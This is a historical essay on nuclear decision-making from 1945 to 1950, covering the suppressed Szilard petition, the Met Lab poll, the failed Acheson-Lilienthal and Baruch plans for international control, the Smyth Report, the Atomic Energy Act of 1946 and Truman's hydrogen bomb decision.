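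After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret. An officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958. In 1946 the Army let Rabinowitch publish the Franck Report, but only with changes, many of which had nothing to do with technical secrets. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, describes a sentence that the censors covered with ink and typed over, which he eventually made out on an original copy. The sentence expressed the committee's fear that a surprise attack would make other countries see the United States "as a nascent Germany", although he is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

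Someone also drew up lists that sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who posts the petition online, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. Few signers worked on weapons after the war. Many could not get clearances, but others did not want such work, so the lists may not have made much difference.

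### The poll at the Met Lab

While Szilard was revising his petition, Compton had Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, poll the scientists there. On July 12, section chiefs showed the questions to some of their staff individually, and each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. About 250 people were eligible, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), and 150 voted. The options and votes below come from *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945).

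| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most militarily effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
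| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two rows. He told Groves that the scientists' papers generally supported the existing plans, and later wrote that 61 percent had favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender.

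The dispute is about what "military demonstration" meant. The phrase came from a letter by Compton, who had used it in his June note on the Franck Report to mean an attack on Japan. But a voter who had never seen that note could easily have pictured a bomb on a remote naval base, or on nothing at all. Even if all 69 of these voters meant an attack on a city, they also wanted a pause afterward for Japan to surrender, which the July 25 order did not provide. Only the 23 people who chose the first option clearly endorsed what the government did.

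It is also wrong to say that the Met Lab opposed using the bomb, since 87 percent of voters chose one of the first three options, all of which allowed full use in the end. The poll was rough, because the section chiefs picked whom to ask, Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and nobody polled Los Alamos.

### Did the scientists have any right to object?

Nobody had elected the scientists, and knowing how to separate plutonium did not qualify them to judge how Japan would react to a warning. They had not seen the invasion plans or the intercepted Japanese messages. A president who let employees overrule military policy because they knew a secret would make government less democratic.

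Szilard argued in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that nobody outside the project could object, because the public didn't know there was a choice to make. People on the project "represent a sample of the population", he wrote, and they alone could form an opinion. He also compared the scientists, who risked only the displeasure of their bosses, with Germans who were blamed for failing to protest under the Nazis even though protest could mean prison or death.

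The signers of Szilard's petition were mostly physicists and chemists who had chosen to work on a weapon, so they were a poor sample of the population. They didn't need to be representative, because Szilard was asking Truman, who held office under the Constitution, to make the decision himself after considering the petition's points, and was not asking for a veto. Giving advice doesn't require a mandate. The War Department had asked Oppenheimer and the rest of the Scientific Panel for their opinion, and they had no mandate either.

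The dissenters also had less to lose if the bomb went unused. When Patterson asked about holding back, Groves told him that it would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. Officials with that worry needed to hear from someone who didn't share it. The Scientific Panel was a poor substitute for the dissenters, since its four members all held senior posts in the project and gave the case for a demonstration a single sentence.

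Clark Clifford, an adviser to Truman, wrote in 1991 that nobody had ever presented the president with a full argument for a demonstration. Truman later told him that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Truman might well have reached the same decision in July 1945 if he had read Szilard's petition and the Franck Report, but he would have known the arguments he was rejecting.

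Some scientists on the project thought that even the president's approval was not enough, and that in a democracy the government should first get the people's support. The account in University of Chicago Magazine calls this impractical because it might have cost many American lives. Franck's committee had similarly proposed that, after a demonstration, the bomb be used on Japan only if the American public approved.

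## What did the United States offer the world in 1946, and why did it fail?

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and bomb factories once an international body controlled the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first. Neither side accepted the other's order of steps, and by early 1947 the talks had effectively failed, though they formally continued. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had raised the idea of international control with Roosevelt and Churchill a year before the Met Lab scientists called for it in the Franck Report.

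### Bohr and the Hyde Park agreement

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. As Bohr recounted in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he wrote Roosevelt a memorandum arguing that any temporary advantage from the bomb "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security" unless countries agreed in time on how to control it. To prevent a secret arms race, they would have to be open about their industry and even their military preparations. No country would do this without a guarantee of its safety, so Bohr wanted to start talking while the Soviet Union was still an ally and the bomb was unfinished.

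Bohr wasn't proposing to hand over designs. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he suggested that the first talks need only ask each government what it would do if the possibilities physicists already knew about came true. He also warned that an approach made after long preparation might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. He was much vaguer about how control would work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about technologies such as AI, note that he didn't specify stages, verification or what would happen to existing bombs.

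In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to reach an agreement on controlling it (*Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, 1944). They also ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Soviet spies had already reported the project, so the decision mostly denied Stalin a sign that the two leaders were willing to tell him about it.

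It isn't clear that Roosevelt's circle understood what Bohr wanted. A few days after Hyde Park, Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush and Churchill's science adviser, Frederick Lindemann, how far they trusted Bohr. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) summarizes Bohr's ideas as disclosing the bomb at once, using it to threaten Germany, and having Britain and the United States control it and keep the peace after the war. Bohr had written to Roosevelt that only a universal agreement would work, which is nearly the opposite of British and American control.

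Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park agreement to none of his advisers, and Truman became president without knowing it existed. American officials then had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the agreement that an officer had flown out to him.

### Bush, Conant and Stimson try again

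Bush feared that working as closely with Britain as Roosevelt intended might drive the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. According to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he told Stimson on September 25 that he was appalled, and that Roosevelt seemed to have "thought the matter only part way through".

Five days later Bush and James Conant gave Stimson an alternative. They expected that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. To head off a race, they proposed that countries exchange scientific information freely through an international organization with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military facility in the world. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* reports that neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded this proposal to Roosevelt. According to Wellerstein's *Biological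 warfare Vannevar Bush's entering wedge* (2012), Bush and Conant also worked openly on rules for biological weapons, secretly hoping to test the kind of approach they would later recommend for the bomb.

In June 1945 the Interim Committee recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb, and said he might also suggest later talks on controlling it. At Potsdam on July 24, Truman approached Stalin without his interpreter and told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without mentioning talks. Stalin, who already knew about the bomb, said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

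Stimson had encouraged this reticence. That same week he had given Truman a paper arguing that the United States should go slowly until the Soviet government granted its citizens basic liberties. By September 11 he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that demanding such changes would only cause resentment. If the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb.

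Stimson wanted to go straight to Moscow with British backing. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would also lock up the bombs it already had if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of all three. He admitted that the Soviets might get a bomb a little sooner, and he did not explain how anyone would check that they had stopped work. He insisted most strongly that the United States not begin at the United Nations, because he thought the Soviets would not take a debate among many small countries seriously. His plan would have raised the number of governments deciding about the bomb from two to three, with other countries joining later.

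Truman discussed the idea with his cabinet on September 21 and asked those present for their views. Patterson agreed completely with Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But Truman went through the United Nations. In November he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. In December the Soviets agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, on condition that it answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Soviet Union, like the Council's other four permanent members, could veto the Council's decisions.

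### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was supposed to work

James Byrnes, by now secretary of state, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. In March 1946, after seven weeks' work, the consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

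The consultants first considered having countries promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check, but decided unanimously that this could not work by itself. A country that wants atomic power and a country that wants bombs take much the same steps for most of the way, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of a plant's owners. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people as well as read meters. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. The consultants doubted that talented people would take such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and would have trouble finding a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

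Rivalry was a deeper problem. As long as each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too.

So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that turned them into bomb material. Inspectors would no longer have to work out why a country was mining uranium, because any mine that the Authority didn't run would be illegal. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The plan was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can keep a chain reaction going. Thorium can be turned into bomb fuel too, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

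The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to evade them. The consultants hoped the chance to work on atomic power and medicine would attract better people than police work would.

The plan depended on separating dangerous activities from safe ones. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either one into a weapon. The dangerous activities were mining and refining, running uranium separation plants, running reactors that made plutonium, and weapons research. Countries and companies could keep the safe activities, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors.

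Power reactors were a borderline case. The consultants thought that countries could safely run them on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with other isotopes of the same element that would make it unsuitable for a bomb. Removing those isotopes would take a large plant and a lot of skill. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Denatured fuel had to come from the Authority's own plants, which would produce about as much power as the safe reactors did, so the Authority would own about half of the world's atomic power.

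Within weeks, scientific advisers cast doubt on this part of the plan, warning in an April 9 press release that denaturing would not always prevent a country from making weapons. A country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or perhaps only months if it already had a hidden plant. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* adds that better bomb designs, which American tests proved in the late 1940s, could also overcome the problem with denatured plutonium. The consultants had at least expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

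The consultants also planned for a breakdown. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a great advantage. If a country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the other countries could seize the plants on theirs. Atomic war would still be possible, but the consultants promised that nobody could prepare for one in secret and that everyone would have some warning.

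### Who would go first?

Moving from an American monopoly to this balance would take years. According to the consultants' chapter on the transition in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the Authority had to start by surveying and controlling raw materials. It would take control of the factories later, and of weapons work last. The United States would also release information gradually, starting with what other governments needed to discuss the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this first release might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb program.

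The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, stressed in its covering letter that the plan required a halt at some stage, but not at the outset or on any particular date. The consultants also reassured American readers that the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed during the transition, since its plants would still be on American soil.

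On March 17, 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes, Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and that he soon regretted the choice. Baruch was 75 and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas.

Baruch kept the Authority and the stages but added penalties, which the consultants had avoided discussing so as not to suggest that they distrusted the Soviets. In his speech to the commission on June 14, reproduced on Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan*, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. This made some sense, since a permanent member caught building a bomb could otherwise have vetoed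 action against itself. But most members of the United Nations were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which relied on the veto to avoid being outvoted.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was the threat of war, and other countries could go to war whatever happened in the Security Council. If they are right, Baruch fought hardest for a change, removing the veto, that would have made the plan little safer and gave the Soviets a respectable reason to refuse it.

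The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as Baruch's only major change. Zaidi and Dafoe count others, including a larger role for private companies in mining and refining. They also criticize his insistence on surveying Soviet resources first, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up much in return. But the consultants had already put raw materials first.

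Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons. Countries would stop making them when it took effect and destroy existing ones within three months. They would work out how to ensure compliance only afterward. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko later told a private meeting that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

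| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the US stops making bombs | At a stage left to later decision | Once controls are working | When the treaty takes effect |
| What happens to existing bombs | No country owns any by the end | The US gives them up after controls are working | Their owners destroy them within three months |
| What the Soviets give up early | Secrecy about uranium, then control of it | Secrecy about uranium | The right to make bombs, with no inspection at first |
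| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | Each country |
| How violators are punished | Not specified | Swift penalties, with no veto | National law, and the Security Council with a veto |

Each government wanted the other to take the early risk. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to surveyors while the Americans were still making bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some.

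Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and Roosevelt's former vice president, presented the Soviet side to Truman in July. He wrote that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The United States, he said, was asking to see both before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game". Truman fired him in September for publicly criticizing American policy toward the Soviet Union.

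### The vote

The Department of Energy calls the next six months "a debate in name only" and finds that neither side showed any inclination to change its position. That is slightly unfair to the Soviets. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising their delegation, told Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the proposal on November 9.

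The Soviets' stated position had changed, but their actual policy probably had not. Control within the Security Council system would have let them keep their veto. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, had privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not get the Soviets to accept inspection.

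Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the United Nations commission adopted Baruch's main principles on December 30, 1946, though some later accounts give December 31. Ten of the twelve members voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and delegates went on talking into 1948.

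### Why the talks failed

Soviet diplomats blamed the failure on the American refusal to give up any bombs until the end of the process, which was certainly a serious obstacle. American officials had a military reason for refusing. They were bringing their soldiers home from Europe while a large Soviet army stayed there, and they thought the bomb made up the difference. They were also confident that their monopoly would last. Baruch himself came to think that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", adding that the Americans had the bomb and the Soviets did not (Williams, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005).

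The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks and tested two of them in public. On July 1, 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, it exploded one over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and on July 25 it set off another there underwater. The tests are unlikely to have made the American offer look more sincere. But they probably did not decide the outcome, because the Soviets were hiding their own bomb program and did not offer to stop it.

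Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he expected to catch up. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. This admission did not protect anyone's reputation, and it fits what Sobolev told Lindsay at the time. Stalin's unwillingness to accept international control is the strongest single explanation for the failure. The other explanations are mostly reasons why the Americans did not offer better terms, which Stalin would probably have refused too.

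Inspection would have been a problem even for a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. To reassure the Americans, inspectors would have needed to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, which would have revealed the location of its factories and defenses to American planners while only the United States had atomic bombs. Less intrusive inspection could have missed a secret plant. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without looking to the Soviets like a threat to their existence. The consultants had hoped to reduce this problem by having the Authority own every mine, but someone would still have had to search for illegal ones.

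Domestic politics explains the American offer better than it explains the Soviet refusal. Any treaty needed a two-thirds Senate vote, so Truman had good reason to choose a negotiator whom conservatives trusted. Meanwhile, Congress was fighting over who would run atomic energy at home, which it settled with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The historian Barton Bernstein found that American scientists spent far more effort on that fight than on analyzing the international plans. A better negotiator and more attentive scientists might have improved the American proposal, but they could not have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb.

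Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one or two would not have saved the talks. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one where the two countries had equal forces or fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

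Others put more weight on American choices. The historian Shane Maddock thinks Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". If he is right, the United States never really tested the Soviets. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version immediately. In 1948, Oppenheimer blamed both sides. He called Soviet noncooperation "a most essential part" of the answer, but criticized the Americans for relying on the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, much as Stimson had advised.

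Zaidi and Dafoe have the better case for 1946, because nobody has found evidence that Stalin would have traded his program for any offer the Americans could have made. Their verdict is less secure for 1944, when Bohr went to Roosevelt. The Soviet effort was still small, the Americans had no bomb to threaten anyone with, and the two countries were fighting the same enemy. Stalin might well have wanted a bomb anyway, but the Americans would have risked little by approaching him early, because they would have told him little he didn't already know.

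The plan might not have lasted even if every government had signed. The consultants assumed that uranium was scarce enough for one agency to own it all. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more, and Summerscales writes that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, inspects plants instead of owning the world's uranium.

### Could a late offer answer the charge of acting alone?

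The offer the United States made in 1946 came too late to give anyone a say in what it had already done. Japan was under occupation and had no seat at the United Nations. But the offer could affect the years ahead, when people everywhere would live with the risk of atomic war. A share in controlling the bomb would have mattered a great deal to them, so the offer counts in the American government's favor if it was sincere.

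The timing was defensible. Only a country that has bombs can give them up, and Roosevelt could hardly have proposed to stop work in 1944 while he still feared that Germany might build one. Few governments have offered to surrender such a large military advantage. The offer was also far more open than the wartime project had been. Byrnes published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as a basis for public discussion, so Americans could read the case for giving up the bomb, whereas the government had built it without presenting a case to them.

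The best objection to the American offer is still the one Bohr made in advance, that the United States should talk to the Soviets before the bomb was finished. By 1946 the United States had used two bombs and was making more. A country that refused the American terms would live under an American monopoly until it could build its own bomb, so even acceptance would have been only partly voluntary. Fear of Germany was a weak reason for Roosevelt to refuse Bohr's request, since Bohr had not asked him to stop the project.

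Unequal bargaining power doesn't make every agreement worthless, or no country could ever make a fair treaty with a stronger one. One test of fairness is whether the Americans would have accepted the same terms if the Soviets had had the bomb instead. Wallace raised roughly this question in his July letter to Truman. He thought Americans would have responded as the Soviets were responding, by making a counterproposal for the record and putting their real effort into building a bomb.

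American officials differed in how sincerely they supported the offer. Oppenheimer and Lilienthal seem to have believed that their plan could work. Baruch's team wanted a deal only if the United States did not have to compromise much, and Groves thought the country should keep the bomb unless the world could enforce an end to war. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946, at about the time Baruch made the offer, the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviets were.

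Soviet insincerity doesn't excuse this, because the United States could have made a more convincing offer whether or not Stalin accepted it. For instance, it could have proposed a temporary halt in bomb production during the talks, as Stimson's plan would have allowed. Lindsay was probably right that the Soviets would still have refused inspection. But the Americans could then have restarted their factories, and other countries would have had more reason to believe they had meant to share control.

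## Were later nuclear decisions made more openly?

After the war, Congress passed a law to govern atomic energy and set up a committee to oversee it, so more people took part in nuclear decisions than under Roosevelt, though the public's role grew much less. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 after four months of mostly secret debate, and several other democracies built their bombs just as secretly. Sweden publicly debated whether to build a bomb for years and never built one.

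### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Smyth had agreed to write it in March 1944 without knowing whether it would be published. American and British officials were still arguing over whether to release it on August 2, and Truman decided to do so only after both bombings, according to Wellerstein.

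Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can act wisely only if they are informed. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained additional information without authorization faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act", as Wellerstein points out in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012).

In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled that both people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible supported the report. The second group reasoned that too many workers knew too much for silence to last, and that an official account would set the limit of what they could say. Stimson, who was in this group, wrote that the aim was "to backfire reckless statements by independent scientists" (reproduced in Ptak, 2008).

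Groves decided what the Smyth Report could include by asking what would help a foreign bomb program. He kept the basic nuclear physics and cut the design of the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The report gave the huge Hanford works only two paragraphs. Groves also wanted Smyth to name more people, because he feared that scientists who felt left out would give away secrets while claiming credit. His limits held for years. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb wrote a book explaining the physics behind the report and submitted it in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and they agreed to drop their discussion of implosion, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

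The Smyth Report explained the project's science to the public better than it explained the decisions. It described how a chain reaction works, but not how officials had chosen Hiroshima or that a committee of Met Lab scientists had proposed demonstrating the bomb first.

In December 1945, *Fortune* magazine surveyed Americans about the atomic bombings, offering more choices than Gallup's poll had in August. About 54 percent thought the United States had been right to use the two bombs as it did, and 23 percent wished it had used many more before Japan could surrender. Some 14 percent would have dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and fewer than 5 percent would have used none. A clear majority approved of the bombing, but few respondents can have known that any project scientists had objected.

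### The scientists go to Congress

The Interim Committee had also prepared a bill for peacetime, written largely by two War Department lawyers. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it, and Truman urged Congress on October 3, 1945, to pass it quickly. The May-Johnson bill would have given sweeping powers to a commission on which military officers could hold the top jobs. May's committee held a single day of hearings, at which Groves, Bush and Conant supported the bill.

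Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence were willing to accept the May-Johnson bill, Oppenheimer with some misgivings, but many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge were not. They expected the Army to go on controlling research, and they objected to penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations, according to the official history on Atomic Archive. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes their argument that the proposed commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because its own security rules could hide whatever people might want to criticize.

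The scientists came to Washington, rented a small office with one secretary and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large labor federation, joined them. May agreed to a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a procedural maneuver, and Truman withdrew his support.

In July, many of the same scientists had failed to get a petition to the president's desk. They had no more authority in October, but they could now speak to legislators and reporters. Smyth thought his report had made this possible, and that with less information Congress could hardly have settled the matter "after open argument rather than by executive fiat". He was judging his own work, but he was probably right, since without the report the scientists would have risked prison for explaining what the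 bill was about.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945, and Truman signed the final version on August 1, 1946. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the program under an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. It could produce bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians advised it on scientific matters, and a committee of officers represented the armed forces.

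Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This addressed the problem of 1944, when seven congressional leaders were told only what the War Department chose to share. The committee's members had a legal right to information and a staff to help them use it. The rest of Congress still had to trust colleagues on matters it could not read about, but it knew about that arrangement and had voted for it.

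The scientists lost the argument over secrecy itself. The act defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, except data the Commission cleared for publication. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a document is secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born classified", as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, and it does not have to belong to the government. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without having seen a government document, has created Restricted Data.

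In some ways, the penalties were stiffer than those the scientists had fought. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data to help a foreign country could get twenty years in prison. If the person meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

McMahon's first draft had been much looser, leaving basic science free and controlling only related technical information. Quist finds that Congress had trouble drawing a line between the two, and news of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States arrived in early 1946, while members were working on the bill. Quist's account is closer to the text of the law than that of the National WWII Museum, which thinks the scientists "succeeded in their broader mission" and got the limits on sharing knowledge relaxed. The scientists did win civilian control, but the civilians in charge enforced stricter secrecy than any earlier peacetime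 law had required.

Wartime secrecy also affected how Congress wrote the act. It barred the exchange of atomic information with other countries for industrial purposes until Congress found that international safeguards were working, and its rules on Restricted Data blocked most other exchanges. Few if any members of Congress knew that Roosevelt had promised Churchill full cooperation after the war, or that Britain had a veto over the bomb's use. Leaders of the Joint Committee were furious when they learned of the veto in 1947, and Britain gave it up in January 1948. By then Britain, cut off from American help, was secretly building its own bomb.

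### The hydrogen bomb

The first large test of the new system came after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". In their design, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding it, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. On October 5, Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed committing money and talent on a scale comparable to the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence also lobbied for it.

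The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. Eight of the nine members met on October 29 and 30, 1949. Three of them, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant, had been party to the 1945 advice to use the atomic bomb without a demonstration. This time all eight opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. It said that a bomb hundreds of times more powerful than existing ones could not be confined to military targets. Six members wanted the United States never to build it, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". They doubted that this would leave the country exposed, since it could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large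 stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They noted that another country's test would probably be detectable even without inspectors. None of the eight members opposed nuclear weapons as such, and in the same report they recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and putting more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield.

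The committee also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. The commissioners split three to two against developing the Super for the time being, but all five supported public discussion. Their November memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, called it inescapable, necessary and desirable. The commissioners, who were well placed to judge the risk, told him that the general principles were so well known that discussing them would give away no secrets. Smyth, by then a commissioner, added that the decision "cannot and should not be secret".

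Truman kept the matter secret anyway, until a senator accidentally revealed it. On November 1, Edwin Johnson, the sponsor of the 1945 bill and by then a member of the Joint Committee, took part in a television debate about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. Johnson argued that there was not, because scientists could not be trusted to keep quiet. He said the big secret they were longing to tell was that they wanted a bomb a thousand times as effective as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, finds no sign that Johnson leaked this on purpose. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on November 18.

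Truman, furious, gave the question of whether to build the hydrogen bomb to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. They met only twice before seeing Truman on January 31, 1950. They advised going ahead, although Lilienthal started to explain his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. When everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, according to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser.

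Truman publicly announced only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The same day, he issued a secret order barring the release of further official information about it without his approval. That March, the physicist Robert Bacher, who had served on the first Atomic Energy Commission, complained about "the fallacy that in secrecy there is security" in a talk excerpted in *The hell bomb*.

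The deliberation was still far better than in 1945. Opponents put their case in writing, and it reached the president through official channels without having to get past Groves. Elected legislators also took part, but on the other side. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word argument for the bomb, and the Joint Committee as a whole was pushing hard for it. Congressional oversight therefore added to the pressure to build the weapon, which casts doubt on the assumption that it would have restrained the Manhattan Project.

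Bundy and Wellerstein differ somewhat on the public's role. Bundy stresses that Truman acted before any real debate could start, since the first articles of any depth appeared only in mid-January. Wellerstein thinks the leak probably pushed Truman into deciding. By Lilienthal's account, Truman said they could have re-examined the question quietly if the senator had kept silent, but people were now so excited that he had no alternative. Both historians can be right, because a partial leak created pressure to act without giving the public enough information to debate the decision.

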